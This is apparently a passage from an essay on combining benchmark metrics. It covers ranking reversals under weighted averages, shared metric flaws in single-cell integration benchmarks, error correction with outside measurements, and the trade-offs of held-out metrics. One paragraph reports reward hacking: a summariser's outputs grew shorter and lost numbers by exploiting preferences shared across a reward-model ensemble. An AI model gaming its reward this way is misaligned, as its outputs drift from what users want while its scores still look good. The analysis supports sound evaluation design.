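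If one model scores higher than another on every task, no set of positive weights can reverse their order in a weighted average. If each model scores higher on at least one task, some weights put the first ahead and others put the second ahead. The lopsided method beats the balanced one by 0.25, 0.25 and 0.10 on three metrics and loses by 0.50 on the fourth. With equal weights, its average is 0.025 higher. If the fourth metric's weight rises from 0.25 to 0.29 and the other three share the rest equally, the balanced method has the higher average. A diverse suite has more pairs of models like this, so small changes in the weights can reverse more of the ranking.

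These are worst cases, in which the search could randomise nearly all of a task's answers. When at least half of each task's answers had to stay correct, the share of reversed pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard fell to 13%, but one of the 100 models still moved about 45 places.

Stability is therefore a poor goal in itself. A benchmark that repeats one task 100 times is perfectly stable. Metrics that all rely on the same cell-type labels can also make a ranking more stable without making it more accurate. If adding a label-free metric changes the ranking, it is likely because that metric measures something the others do not.

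### Errors that no rule removes

Any rule that meets Arrow's second condition must put a method first if it wins on every metric, even if it wins by exploiting a flaw that all the metrics share. This is why changing the rule would not put the fetal lung atlas's own embedding ahead of Islander.

Likewise, adding more reward models reduces only the errors that they don't share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* proves that, for n models with unbiased errors, the gap to the ideal result shrinks at a rate of 1/√n, so using four times as many models roughly halves it. But in one experiment by Eisenstein and colleagues, a summariser's outputs quickly became shorter and less likely to contain numbers because the whole group of reward models shared those preferences.

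Afrin and Shihab show that an error in an outside measurement can look exactly like an error shared by the metrics. If the measurement underrates an output, all the metrics will seem to overrate it together. They propose calculating each metric's apparent errors against two outside measurements with unrelated errors and keeping only the part common to both, since mistakes in one measurement should not appear in the other. They recommend measurements of different kinds, such as an exact check of the answer and a separate judge. For integrated cells, the two could be proteins measured on the surface of the same cells and the cells' positions in the tissue.

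### Keeping metrics out of development

Organisers can also hold out some metrics so that developers cannot tune against them. If a method's score rises on the published metrics but not on the held-out ones, the developer may have overfitted to the published metrics.

Removing metrics from the published score makes it noisier, but often only slightly. If each metric's error has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the errors have a correlation of 0.5, going from 13 metrics to 10 raises the standard deviation of the mean's error from 0.073 to 0.074. If the errors are independent, it rises from 0.028 to 0.032.

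Keeping a metric secret has greater drawbacks. Rautenstrauch and Ohler could show what was wrong with batch silhouette because its formula was public, and outsiders cannot check a secret metric in the same way. Organisers could publish the formula and withhold only the data it needs, but developers could then train for the formula on other data, as Guo and Henao did with a relative of scGraph. A held-out metric also becomes less useful over time, because developers learn something about it from each result that organisers report. Organisers would have to report results rarely, perhaps only for finished methods, which would leave developers with less guidance.

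The most informative metric to hold out is one that measures something the published metrics miss, but removing it from the score also removes the incentive to preserve what it measures. If cell-cycle conservation were the only metric sensitive to cell division, holding it out would show whether methods had damaged that signal, but it would also make that damage more likely.

Organisers can avoid this by measuring each important quality in two ways that have different flaws, then publishing one metric and holding out the other. The second measurement will often require new laboratory work, as it would for surface proteins, or human judges. The WMT organisers could afford human judges for only some of the entries.
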